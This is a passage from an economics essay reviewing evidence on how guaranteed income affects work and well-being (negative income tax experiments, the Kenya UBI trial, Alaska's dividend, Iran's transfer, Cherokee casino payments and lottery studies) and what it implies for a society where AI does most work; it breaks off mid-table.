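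The timing of enrolment may explain the result in Seattle. The whole comparison group entered in December 1970, but half of the recipient group entered between August and October 1971, after the near-collapse of Boeing had pushed local unemployment to 14 per cent. Men in the recipient group were already earning less than those in the comparison group before they received any payments. The finding that the guarantee broke up marriages, which helped turn Congress against the policy, also came entirely from Seattle. Riddell and Riddell found no significant effect on separations in Denver or Manitoba.

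Riddell and Riddell dropped Gary and Seattle and re-estimated the rest. They restored the New Jersey families left out of the original analysis, which had used only about half the sample, mainly couples who stayed together and answered most of the interviews. The Manitoba experiment had run out of money before anyone could analyse it properly. Riddell and Riddell collected missing paper records for Winnipeg, where the organisers had assigned families at random, and increased the sample of couples by 65 per cent to 821. The table gives the average change among everyone offered the guarantee.

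| | Women's hours | Women's employment | Men's hours | Men's employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −21% | −22% | −10% | −6% |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg) | −26% | −17% | −8% | −5% |
| New Jersey | −36% | −32% | no significant change | no significant change |

Reviewers had generally regarded the effects as small or indistinguishable from zero except in Seattle-Denver. An earlier study of Manitoba estimated that men worked only 17 fewer hours a year. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce that result, and their own estimate is 123 fewer hours.

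The falls for women look larger as percentages than in hours. Few wives in the New Jersey experiment had jobs, so a 36 per cent fall there amounts to 86 hours a year, less than two hours a week. The new figures are not far above the averages Burtless reported in 1986, 7 per cent for husbands and 17 per cent for wives. The main change is that the results for Manitoba, and for women in New Jersey, now agree with those for Denver.

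Families had a reason to hide earnings, since reporting them reduced the payment. When earlier researchers checked the survey answers against unemployment insurance records, the fall in earnings disappeared in Gary and almost disappeared for wives in Seattle-Denver. Riddell and Riddell also rely on what families reported, so some of the fall they found may be due to undeclared work.

The Manitoba records include answers about happiness and home life that researchers had not analysed before. The share of people who said they were happy rose by about 5 percentage points, from 85 per cent among women and 80 per cent among men. Satisfaction with the marriage rose by 12 points for women and 7 for men. The guarantee also raised the share of women who were satisfied with their husbands' help around the house by about 15 points, from 57 per cent in the comparison group. Women also went to church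 more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of a fuller social life.

These gains come from one city, and the American experiments do not clearly support them. Katharine Bradbury, reviewing those experiments for Munnell's volume, reported no effect on psychological well-being or participation in community life. In the OpenResearch trial, well-being improved in the first year and then fell back.

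### Four decades later

Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, traced Seattle-Denver participants through Social Security records up to 2013. The surviving experimental data contain no names, so Price and Song matched families with at least two children to birth records and identified about half of the people in those families. The earnings figures come from government records, so former recipients could not have distorted them by hiding work from the researchers.

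After the experiment, adults whose families had received the guarantee earned an average of 1,800 dollars a year less, in 2013 prices, than those in the comparison group. That is about 7 per cent of average earnings. They were 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, but not significantly more likely to receive them. Their children showed no significant difference on any of the main measures, including earnings.

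The gap appeared later. Recipients worked about 12 per cent fewer hours during the experiment, but in the two years after it ended their hours and earnings were not significantly different from the comparison group's. Most of the later loss came between the ages of 50 and 60. If the guarantee had simply given people a habit of not working, the effect should have been largest just after the payments stopped.

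Price and Song consider several other explanations. Recipients may have saved some of the money and retired earlier, or they may have lost skills while away from work and ended up in worse careers. Price and Song (2018), a later version of the paper, suggests that changes of occupation may have been responsible. The 2025 appendix gives this some support, since people who had received a three-year guarantee ended up in jobs that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language. Recipients' attitudes to work barely changed. The clearest difference among men was that recipients were slightly more inclined to agree that a man who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect.

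The 2018 version, a Princeton working paper, repeats the 1,800-dollar and 6.3-point estimates. The appendix, dated October 2025, is on the American Economic Association's website, which suggests that one of its journals has accepted the study. The published estimates may differ from those in the working papers.

The failed randomisation in Seattle is a more serious problem. About 43 per cent of the families in Price and Song's sample lived there. Price and Song adjust for earnings before the experiment, but this may not remove all the effects of joining the experiment during the Boeing slump. A separate estimate for Denver would be more convincing.

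### What follows for a lifelong guarantee

Temporary payments probably do understate the response, at least for generous support. Burtless estimated that the error for a modest negative income tax was probably no more than a third. If the experiments measured only two thirds of the full response, the average falls in work of 7 per cent for husbands and 17 per cent for wives would become about 10 and 25 per cent, and both groups would still do most of the work they did before.

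But Burtless reached that limit partly by assuming that the experiments had exaggerated the response, because people temporarily lost less income by taking time off. This offset some of the understatement. Lifelong support with no withdrawal rate would not create this temporary incentive, so the error could be larger. Stephens's results weaken the evidence that people respond more to a five-year guarantee than to a three-year one, but they don't show how people would respond to forty years. Watts could not remember anyone who took the grant, left work and "sat on the porch and whittled for three years", but anyone who did would still have needed a job in the fourth year.

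The experiments also leave open whether people who worked less became more dependent on the support. An optimist can point to Manitoba, where couples worked less and reported being happier and agreeing more about housework. They seem to have used the money to arrange their lives as they preferred. A pessimist can answer that their happiness does not rule out dependence, because people may be content with help that is making them less able to manage without it.

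To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what people did after the help ended. In Seattle and Denver, former recipients soon worked about as much as everyone else, which is evidence against dependence. However, they earned less decades later, which may be a sign of it. Researchers in Manitoba collected no data after the payments ended, so nobody knows how the happier couples managed without them.

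## Kenya: payments promised for twelve years

In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began monthly payments to every adult in 44 villages in rural Kenya and promised to continue them for twelve years. The guarantee was shorter than Denver's twenty years but covered far more people. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares these villages with others that received two years of payments, a single lump sum or nothing. Paying whole villages addresses one of Danaher's complaints about GiveDirectly's earlier work, that it reached only selected households.

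### Four groups of villages

The researchers chose 295 villages in Siaya and Bomet, two of Kenya's poorer counties, and assigned each village to a group at random.

| Group | Villages | People, roughly | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve years | 44 | 5,000 | 75 US cents a day, paid monthly |
| Two years | 80 | 8,800 | 75 US cents a day, paid monthly |
| Lump sum | 71 | 8,800 | About 500 dollars, in two instalments |
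| Comparison | 100 | 11,000 | Nothing |

The daily amount was meant to cover staple food and perhaps some health care and schooling. Before the payments began, 85 per cent of households had gone hungry at least once in the past year. Each adult was entitled to separate payments, so a woman who left her partner kept her own money.

Interviewers returned between October 2019 and January 2020 and reached 97 per cent of households. By then all three paid groups had received about the same amount per person. Any difference between the twelve-year and two-year villages should therefore come from what people expected to receive later.

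These are still the most recent detailed results, so the published evidence covers roughly the first two years of the twelve-year promise. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) adds no results from this trial. Its finding that recipients were spending 12 per cent more up to seven years later comes from a separate programme in Siaya. Tavneet Suri, an MIT economist and one of the researchers, told NPR, "We need to see if these effects last," according to MIT News.

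### People changed jobs but did not work less

The table shows how many hours a household worked in a year.

| | Comparison villages | Change in twelve-year villages |
|---|---|---|
| Wage work | 1,032 | −100 |
| Own business outside farming | 523 | +96 |
| Own farm | 1,197 | +66 |
| Total | 2,752 | +62 |

The rise in total work could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 per cent to a rise of about 7 per cent, so a large drop in work is very unlikely. The fall in wage work is statistically significant and came from people doing less farm labour for others. Workers from outside the villages seem to have filled those jobs, and wages for hired labour rose.

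Other trials in poor countries have had similar results. A review of 115 studies found that, on average, unconditional cash increased the amount people worked. Knight (2026) reproduces the review's abstract in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*.

McFarland hoped that people would follow their friends out of work, but this did not happen in the first two years, even though every adult in the village received the money and expected it for a decade. However, the payments were only 75 cents a day, which Banerjee and colleagues put at about 11 per cent of household spending in the comparison villages. Recipients were still very poor, and few could have stopped working even if they had wanted to. People also reported their own working hours, and two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

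### Why money expected later changes what people do now

The three ways of paying had different effects on local business.

| Change relative to comparison villages | Twelve years | Two years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5% | +20% |
| Revenue | +41% | +15% | +72% |
| Revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Value of business and farm assets | +36% | +16% | +29% |

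The lump-sum villages did at least as well as the twelve-year villages, although each adult in the twelve-year villages will eventually receive about 3,300 dollars, more than six times as much. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who was not involved in the study, called the finding impressive in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023).

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which some households could run a profitable business but can't afford to open one. They can't borrow the money, and they have no safe place to save. Each month a household's wealth changes like this:

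wealth next month = return × (wealth now + income − spending).

Until the household opens the business, savings shrink because the return is below 1. Opening it requires a large payment that the household can't get back. After that, the return is above 1, so money put into the business grows.

An invented example shows why the length of the promise matters. Suppose a kiosk costs 300 dollars to open, and each dollar spent on stock brings a profit of 50 cents. A household that can buy only 150 dollars of stock before its payments end makes 75 dollars, so it loses 225 overall. If it can buy that much stock every year for ten years, it makes 750 dollars and ends up 450 ahead. Even if both households have the same cash today, only the one with ten years of payments has a reason to spend less now so it can open the kiosk.

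In the researchers' simulation, a household has 1,432 dollars, adjusted for local prices, and needs 2,900 to start a business. A lump sum of 3,000 covers the cost immediately. Monthly payments are 131 dollars, so filling the gap with them alone would take more than eleven months even if savings kept their value. The simulation shortens the timetable so that short-term payments last twelve months, which means they would stop at about the time the business opened. The household with short-term payments therefore doesn't try, while the one with long-term payments saves up and invests.

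When the researchers halve the cost of opening, or double the payments, all three households invest. In this model, the length of the promise matters only when money is scarce enough to keep people from starting.

Savings club contributions offer some support for the explanation. Members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot, which turns small payments into a large one. Households in the twelve-year villages paid in 192 dollars a year more than comparison households, while the difference was 22 dollars in the two-year villages and 44 in the lump-sum villages. However, these figures come from a 2022 phone survey that covered the previous three years. The two-year villages were no longer receiving money for most of that time, so part of the gap may be because their households had no payments left to contribute.

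The difference may also have other causes. A guaranteed income might make people more willing to take risks, or people might open shops because their neighbours will have money for years. Borrowing against future payments seems a less likely explanation, since household debt did not rise in the twelve-year villages.

The evidence that the promise itself raised investment is also weaker than the table suggests. If the promise had no effect, a gap in the number of businesses as large as the one between the twelve-year and two-year villages would still arise by chance about one time in eight. There is much stronger evidence of a difference between the lump sum and the two-year payments, which were worth the same amount. That difference supports a shortage of capital, or money to invest, more than it supports an effect of the long promise. Niehaus and Suri (2024), in *Cash Transfers*, still list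 the value of transfers where financial markets work badly as an unsettled question.

### The customers

In these villages, the programme gave families the capital to open a kiosk and gave their neighbours money to spend there. Most of the new trade was in shops selling goods made elsewhere, and households spent a larger share of their budgets close to home. Suri told the journalist Philippa Kelly, in *AI is coming for our jobs!*, that the new businesses "are doing great because there's money around".

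Cash let a family take up an opportunity it couldn't otherwise afford, someone worked at it, and customers paid for the result. The profit made the work worthwhile and could pay for more stock. Caitlin Tulloch, who directs research at GiveDirectly, likewise told a panel hosted by Asterisk Magazine in October 2025 that cash helps most where there are schools and roads to markets.

In *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses, but the payments were still keeping hunger, sickness and depression somewhat lower than in the comparison villages. The surveys coincided with the lean season before harvest, so the pandemic may not explain all of the lost income.

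A programme in Uganda suggests that a shortage of capital may only delay people in raising their earnings. GiveDirectly reports that young people there who received one-off grants of about 375 dollars each earned more than non-recipients for up to four years. By the ninth year non-recipients had largely caught up, perhaps because they had slowly saved what the grant supplied at once. The gap reopened for men in the twelfth year, during the pandemic, when recipients kept more of their work and income.

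### The same family when AI runs the kiosk

If the family received its lump sum in a society where AI runs every business better than a person can, it might still buy a kiosk, or a share in one, and collect a profit. But the family's return to effort, which is what its own additional work adds to the result, would be zero, because an AI would order the stock and keep the accounts whether or not anyone in the family worked. Researchers who counted businesses and revenue in such a village could record a boom even though nobody there had done any work.

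With abundance provided by AI, the neighbours would have money to spend but no reason to spend it on something a person had made or sold. If everyone already had all the goods they needed, the shortage of capital would be gone too. Cash made these Kenyan villagers more enterprising because it removed an obstacle to paid activity. The business results give no reason to expect more money to have that effect where both the obstacle and the paid activity have disappeared.

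Security might still help people act. Suri told HuffPost, according to MIT News, that a basic income provides some insurance: "If something bad happens, you have a fallback." The reasoning about the kiosk also applies to unpaid projects. The first year of learning the violin is tedious and nobody can get it back, so starting makes more sense for someone who expects to have many years free to play. This holds even without a paying audience, provided the person wants to play and not only to hear the music.

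The trial offers evidence that people felt relief, but little about what they did outside work. In the comparison villages, 47 per cent of people had scores that suggested depression. The share was 8 percentage points lower in the twelve-year villages but only 4 points lower in the lump-sum villages, where business had grown at least as much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that lump-sum recipients worried more because they had already invested and had no more money coming. That fits the idea that security is valuable in itself. The published results cover paid work and farming, but not music, volunteering or other projects people take up for their own sake.

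One result favours the pessimist. When the researchers asked people how far they felt in control of their own lives, scores were slightly lower in the twelve-year villages than in the comparison villages. They write that the money seems "to disempower the households even as it makes them happier", and they call the result puzzling. It matters here because feeling in control is close to what this argument means by agency.

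The result is also fragile. The difference is 0.2 on a scale where the comparison villages averaged 16.75, it passes only the loosest usual test of significance, and the researchers examined dozens of outcomes. Scores in the other two paid groups also fell, but by amounts that could be due to chance. People whose income depends on a foreign charity may be right to feel a little less in control, and may still do more for themselves. People in the same villages opened businesses and saved more, which does not suggest passivity.

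### Whether the results bear on AI

Kelly's article is about AI and jobs, but the remarks it quotes from Suri concern Kenya. Kelly reports that Suri is cautious even there, where poverty is a more pressing problem than automation, and thinks a government programme must first be shown to be beneficial. In the same article, Widerquist expects people who lose their jobs to AI to crowd into worse-paid work, at least in the short term. The Kenyan results are more relevant to that future than to one in which AI provides abundance. Someone stuck in a bad job could use capital to leave it and start a small business, provided people still buy what such businesses sell.

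Asked at the Asterisk panel whether people would find productive things to do with their time, Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, said that people given resources and freedom don't gamble and drink the money away but "find creative endeavors" and start businesses. The trial supports him on drink, since recipients reported no more drinking of their own and saw fewer neighbours drinking daily. His claim that the lump sum did best on "basically every indicator" is overstated, because it reduced depression least, and young children's growth improved only in the two-year villages.

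Earlier in the discussion, Tulloch described how cash can support an economy's long-run transformation. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who chaired the panel, replied that this works as long as there is "economically productive work" for people afterwards, but that there might not be any. Tulloch asked what counts as productive and pointed to Ireland, which pays some artists a basic income. She argued that other people may be willing to pay for art even though it doesn't produce food or AI models.

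Piper accepted that there would be plenty to do, and imagined writing stories for a hundred friends and running a homeschooling group. But she feared that people who are no longer needed to produce goods or enforce laws would lose their power over those who control production. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, shared this concern and doubted that a policy that works well in poor countries would also work well in rich ones. Huang preferred to spread ownership of the assets that produce the wealth.

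Allardice said he didn't care much about this problem while 800 million people remained in extreme poverty. That is a reason to give money to poor people now, and the trial supports doing so. But it doesn't answer Piper, because the Kenyan villagers earned their new incomes by selling things to neighbours who still needed people to do the selling.

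## Alaska, Iran and the Eastern Cherokee: payments to whole populations

GiveDirectly paid every adult in its Kenyan villages, but a few dozen villages hold too few people to change wages or attitudes across a country. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents every year since 1982. Iran began paying most of its citizens in 2010, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared casino profits among its adult members since 1996. These programmes come closer than any trial to testing McFarland's suggestion that people might give up work once everyone around them could afford to.

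Payments to whole populations are also harder to study, because they leave no unpaid group inside the population. Researchers can compare the population with outsiders, who may differ in other ways, or compare recipients who got more money with those who got less. The second comparison misses anything that affects all recipients equally, such as a change in attitudes to work.

### Alaska's dividend

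Alaska began to receive large sums of oil money in the 1970s, and legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly 900 million dollars. Voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties. Since 1982 the state has used some of the fund's returns to pay a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for at least twelve months. Children receive the same amount as adults. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, put the average payment at about 3,900 dollars a year per household.

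Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was 331 dollars a person in 1984 and 2,072 in 2015. In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due 1,000 dollars each plus 200 dollars towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). White (2026) reported in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* that a financial adviser in Anchorage recommended saving a third of the payment, spending a third and splurging the rest. This advice suits a yearly bonus, and the payment is too small to live on.

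To estimate what would have happened without the dividend, Jones and Marinescu built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other states that resembled Alaska before the payments began. For employment they drew on Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose weights that add up to 1 and make the mix match Alaska between 1977 and 1981 on employment, age, sex, schooling and types of industry. The estimated effect in each later year is

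effect = employment rate in Alaska − sum over the other states of (weight × employment rate in that state).

They then repeated the calculation for other states and other starting years, 1,836 times in all, to see how large a gap can arise when no dividend has begun. About 94 per cent of these calculations produced a larger gap in employment than the one found for Alaska when its dividend began.

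| | Average effect, 1982–2014 | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people working part-time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of people in work | −0.8 | −1.8 to +0.2 |

Part-time work rose by 17 per cent from its earlier level. The increase seems to come mainly from married women, whose part-time rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, while the change for men was small enough to be due to chance. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, although Jones and Marinescu can't rule out that others entered the labour force to work part-time.

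The part-time result depends on which states are used for comparison. When the researchers used one set of weights for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work was no longer significant and employment rose by 3.2 points. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, part-time work hardly changed. None of these versions shows a fall in employment. Alaska had also repealed its income tax in 1980, which could have encouraged people to work and hidden a fall, but the researchers found no sign of this before the dividend began.

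### How local spending can offset the income effect

A result near zero is surprising because other researchers have found that people work less when they receive unearned income. Jones and Marinescu argue that the dividend did have this effect, but that local spending offset much of it. When every household in Anchorage receives money in the same month, restaurants and builders get more business and need more staff.

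They check whether the sizes are plausible with figures from earlier research. At 3 per cent interest, a lifetime of dividends is worth about 119,000 dollars to a household today. A study of Swedish lottery winners found that 140,000 dollars lowers employment by about 2 percentage points, so the income effect should be

−2 × 119,000 / 140,000 ≈ −1.7 points.

For the effect of spending, they assume that people spend half of the dividend, that 69 per cent of this spending stays in the state, and that every 100,000 dollars of it supports 1.9 jobs. The average dividend was 1,495 dollars in 2010 prices, so the share of people in work should rise by

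0.69 × 0.5 × 1.9 × 1,495 / 100,000 ≈ 0.0098,

or 1.0 point. In a town of 100,000 people, that means about 150 million dollars in dividends, 52 million in extra local sales and 980 jobs. The two effects together give a fall of 0.7 points, which is close to the measured result given its wide margin.

But a fall of 1.7 points also lies within that margin, so the data are compatible with no offset at all, and the case for an offset depends on other evidence. Jones and Marinescu looked separately at industries that sell mainly to local customers and industries that sell to the rest of the world, since only the local ones should benefit when Alaskans spend more. Employment did not change in the local industries and fell by 4.8 points in the others. They expected this pattern, but the mix of states matched Alaska poorly on these outcomes before 1982, and they call the result suggestive.

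A 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another, using differences in payments by family size and year, and found that unearned income reduced hours of work. Extra business in the state helps large and small families alike, so this comparison removes that influence and leaves the income effect.

The offset may also be smaller than the calculation implies, because the state could have spent the oil money on services that also employ people, such as schools. Jones and Marinescu found signs that Alaska spent less on education after the dividend began.

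On the researchers' account, some people wanted to work less, and employers with more customers hired others. This matters for the argument about passivity because total employment can stay level while particular people withdraw from work. Alaska therefore does not prove, as optimists sometimes claim, that a payment to everyone leaves people's willingness to work unchanged.

### Iran's national transfer

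In December 2010 the Iranian government raised the prices of bread and energy, which it had long subsidised, by two to nine times. It compensated each person with 455,000 rials a month, then worth about 45 dollars. Officials had planned to pay only poorer households but couldn't reliably identify them, so they paid everyone who registered. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) reports that the money reached more than 70 million people and amounted to 28 per cent of the median household income per person.

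The same payment made a much bigger difference to the poor. After subtracting the rise in energy bills, it equalled 49 per cent of the previous year's household spending for the poorest fifth of people and 5 per cent for the richest fifth, according to an earlier version of the study, a dissertation chapter by Mostafavi Dehzooei. The poorest Iranians thus gained proportionally more than participants in the OpenResearch trial, while nearly everyone else in their country was receiving the money too.

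Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei made two comparisons. They first compared households paid from the start with the approximately 30 per cent that registered too late to receive the first three months of payments. If the money discouraged work, people in the late households should have cut back their work more than the others when their payments started. The researchers also compared households for which the payment was a large share of spending with households for which it was small, and followed the same people from one year to the next.

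Neither comparison showed a fall in hours worked or in the share of people in the labour force. The only clear changes were increases among women and self-employed men. IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* suggests that women may have used the money for child care or transport, and that the self-employed may have expanded their businesses.

In the earlier version's comparison based on late registration, the money led men to work an estimated 1.3 hours a week more, but the margin of error ran from about 3 hours fewer to 5.6 hours more. A moderate fall in hours could therefore go undetected in data like these. The evidence for women is mixed. In the comparison based on the size of the payment, the dissertation's estimates for women were close to zero, and women's employment had been following different trends in rich and poor households before the programme.

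The dissertation did find one large fall in working hours, among young wage earners. Those whose payments started late cut their working week by 9 hours more than those who had been receiving money all along. In a 2017 working paper, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei likewise made an exception for young people with weak ties to the labour market. Mostafavi Dehzooei thinks some of them may have spent the time studying, but only 62 observations concern young people who were both working and at school. The comparison based on the size of the payment showed no fall among the young. The finding is therefore weak, though it concerns a group whose habits were still forming.

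A more basic limit is that both methods compare Iranians with other Iranians. If the programme had made idleness more acceptable throughout the country, early and late recipients would have changed together, and neither method would have detected it. National totals can't show whether this happened, because the United States and other countries tightened sanctions soon after the payments began and demand for labour fell. Although Iran's programme was nearly universal, the study measures how the payments affected individual households and leaves out most of any further effect of paying almost everyone.

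According to IGC, President Hassan Rouhani apparently tried to end Iran's programme because he doubted poor people's willingness to work, but parliament overturned the decision.

Inflation weakened Iran's cash payment more than its critics did. *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact of Iran's Universal Cash Transfer* (Enami and Lustig, 2018) estimates that rising prices cut the payment's real value nearly in half within five years. *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022) reports that by 2021 the original 45 dollars had shrunk to about 1.50 dollars at market exchange rates. In May 2022 the government raised the payment to between 10 and 14 dollars for most people.

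During protests over prices in January 2026, the government announced a further credit of about 7 dollars a month for every citizen (Washington Examiner, *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests*). The credit was to last four months, and the minimum wage was roughly 100 dollars a month (Arab News, *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests*). An Iranian who had stopped working in 2011 and relied on the transfer would have needed another income within a few years, although the government never formally withdrew it.

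### The Eastern Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on its reservation in the mid-1990s and began paying part of the profits to every adult member twice a year. Members receive the money whether or not they work, and continue to receive it if they move away. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) puts the average at about 6,000 dollars a year for each adult, while Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* gives about 4,000. The payments made up a quarter to a third of many households' income. They had no planned end date, so families could treat them as permanent.

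Researchers happened to be studying local children already. The Great Smoky Mountains Study had begun in 1993 with 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 from eleven counties, including 350 American Indian children. Researchers interviewed the children and their parents each year until the children were 16, then interviewed the children again at 19 and 21.

Akee and colleagues used the children's ages to measure the effect of the money. Those who were 9 at the start spent about six years of childhood in a household with payments, and those who were 13 spent about two. A simple comparison between them would also pick up anything else that had changed in the area, so the researchers subtracted the same difference among neighbours who received nothing:

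effect = (youngest − oldest, in Cherokee families) − (youngest − oldest, in other families).

Four more years of payments made the youngest children about 15 percentage points more likely to finish high school by 19. Those whose families had been poor before the casino opened had completed almost a year more of education by 21. Children in families with payments also attended school for about two and a half more days each quarter, or nearly four more if the family had been poor.

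In the 2010 version, Akee and colleagues report that an extra 4,000 dollars a year for the poorest households made 16- and 17-year-olds 22 per cent less likely to commit a minor crime. The earlier paper found no difference in arrests at ages 18 to 21, when the young people were no longer under their parents' control.

Akee and colleagues found no change in the share of mothers or fathers in the labour force, and weak evidence that mothers moved towards fuller employment, but they had no record of hours worked. The casino also created jobs nearby, which could have hidden a fall in people's willingness to work. The benefits to children remained after the researchers adjusted for each family's distance from the casino, but this adjustment does not fully separate the effects of the jobs and the money on parents.

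Family relationships improved. Parents reported supervising their children better, children reported fewer unpleasant interactions with their mothers, and fathers were less likely to be arrested. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) found in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* that the money also reduced emotional and behavioural problems among the children and made them more agreeable and conscientious. The children who started with the most severe problems improved most.

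Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and to see things through, is close to what this argument means by agency. If unearned income reduced it, children who spent their teenage years in families that received the money should have become less conscientious, but they became more so. This partly answers the worry that trials include only adults with settled habits. However, the children were at least 9 when the study began, they still grew up expecting to need a job, and their teachers still required them to do their own work.

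### Whether idleness became normal

The three comparisons differ in how much of the effect of paying everyone they could capture.

| | Who is compared with whom | Would a shared change in attitudes show? |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | The state with a mix of other states | Yes |
| Iran | Early with late recipients, and poor with rich | Mostly not |
| Eastern Cherokee | Tribal families with their neighbours | Within the tribe, yes |

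Alaska is also the only one of the three with decades of evidence on work. The parents in North Carolina stopped giving interviews when their children turned 16, so the record of their work covers only the first few years of payments.

Over more than thirty years, Alaska's employment rate did not fall steadily further below that of the comparison states, as it should have if idleness had spread from person to person. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu describe, 55 per cent of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on willingness to work, 21 per cent said the effect was positive and 16 per cent said it was negative. People may not be good judges of this, but their answers do not suggest that the community had stopped valuing work.

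The gap in part-time work widened over the years, which is the closest evidence of the ripple McFarland hoped for. But the widening could equally be an error that grew with time, because the mix of states compared with Alaska resembled it in 1981 but may have had little in common with it by 2014. In either case, a married woman who moves to part-time work is still working.

McFarland's ripple can start only if some people stop working. Jarow puts the cost of living for an American family of four at 104,000 dollars a year, and the 2026 payments of 4,800 dollars would cover less than 5 per cent of that. Few Alaskans could have left work on that amount, so their neighbours had few people to imitate. The long Alaskan record is good evidence that small universal payments don't create a norm of idleness, but we can't learn from it whether payments large enough to live on would. A small tribe with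 a very profitable casino could pay that much, and we would learn more from carefully comparing its members' lives with their neighbours' than from anything in Alaska.

Effects on prices are even less certain. Jones and Marinescu leave the effect on consumer prices to future research. In Iran, the payments began alongside steep rises in energy prices and shortly before sanctions tightened, so the payments' effect on inflation is hard to isolate.

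### When machines meet the extra demand

Alaska's payments come from an asset that the public owns, and the state does not tax wages to fund them. In this respect Alaska is closer than any trial to a society where AI provides abundance. The public wealth funds Altman prefers would work in much the same way, with AI companies in place of oil wells.

But the spending offset depends on businesses hiring people to meet extra demand, which AI would make unnecessary. If machines cook, serve and clean, a busy restaurant can fill extra orders without hiring anyone. In the calculation above, every 100,000 dollars of local spending supported 1.9 jobs. The table repeats Jones and Marinescu's calculation with fewer jobs for each 100,000 dollars and everything else unchanged.

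| Jobs per 100,000 dollars of spending | Effect of spending | Income effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (their figure) | +1.0 points | −1.7 points | −0.7 points |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

A larger dividend would not help in the last row, because spending there creates no jobs. The rows apply to a transition period, when many people still have jobs they could leave but new spending goes increasingly to machines. During that period, a universal payment could reduce employment by more than Alaska's experience suggests, even if people's attitudes to work did not change.

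Some customers might keep paying for a human cook because they like the idea of one. Their spending would then support jobs, and the offset would continue on a smaller scale. Some human labour would still earn money in that society, so it would be a milder case than the target setting.

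## Lottery winners: large sums for life

Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, but some lottery prizes would support a person for life. Winners are chosen at random, and the money is theirs for good. Lotteries are therefore closer to a random gift of lasting wealth than any cash trial is, and economists have used them to measure how such a gift affects work and well-being.

### Comparing players who had the same chance

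Among people who held the same number of tickets in the same lottery draw, only luck determines who wins how much, so comparing them works like a trial with random assignment. Simply comparing winners with everyone else would mislead, because people who buy many tickets win more often and may differ in other ways from people who buy few.

In 2017 Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, sorted about 200,000 Swedish players into groups with equal chances. One group contained 1,509 people who had each won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw of a savings scheme that awarded prizes instead of interest. Other groups came from a scratch-card lottery that invited winners onto a morning television show, where they drew a second ticket worth between 50,000 and 5 million kronor. The researchers estimated

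yearly earnings after the draw = group average + effect × prize + other influences.

Within a group, the other influences have no connection with the size of the prize.

American tax records don't show how many tickets people bought. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, instead compared 90,731 people who won at least 30,000 dollars with people who won in later years:

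effect = change in winners' earnings − change in the earnings of people who had not yet won.

Both groups played the lottery, and their earnings moved in parallel until the first group won. The winners' earnings then fell by about 10 per cent within a year and stayed down.

The oldest of the three studies has the largest prizes and the weakest randomisation. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) covers 496 people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. Of these, 237 had won prizes paid over 20 years, and the other 259, the comparison group, had won a single small prize. Fewer than half of those sent the survey answered it, and winners of larger prizes were less likely to answer. The comparison group was also older and better educated.

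### Putting the estimates on one scale

The three teams reported their results in different forms. In Massachusetts, winners earned about 10 cents less for every dollar of prize money they received each year. In Sweden, a household's yearly earnings fell by 1.31 kronor for every 100 kronor won, and the winner's own earnings accounted for 1.07 kronor of that fall. In the American tax records, household earnings fell by 2.34 dollars a year for every 100 dollars of extra wealth.

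To compare them, we can convert each prize into the yearly income it would provide until the winner turned 80, at 2.5 per cent interest. For a Swede who wins at 49, 100 kronor provides about 4.5 kronor a year, so each krona of lifelong income lowers household earnings by

1.31 / 4.5 ≈ 0.29 kronor.

Massachusetts lottery winners received their prizes in 20 yearly payments, and they earned 10 cents less a year for each dollar of yearly payment. Twenty payments of one dollar are worth about 16 dollars at the start, which would provide a 47-year-old with 69 cents a year until age 80. Measured against that longer stream of income, winners gave up about 15 cents of earnings per dollar.

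| | Size of prizes | Yearly fall in earnings per 100 of wealth | Fall per dollar of lifelong yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
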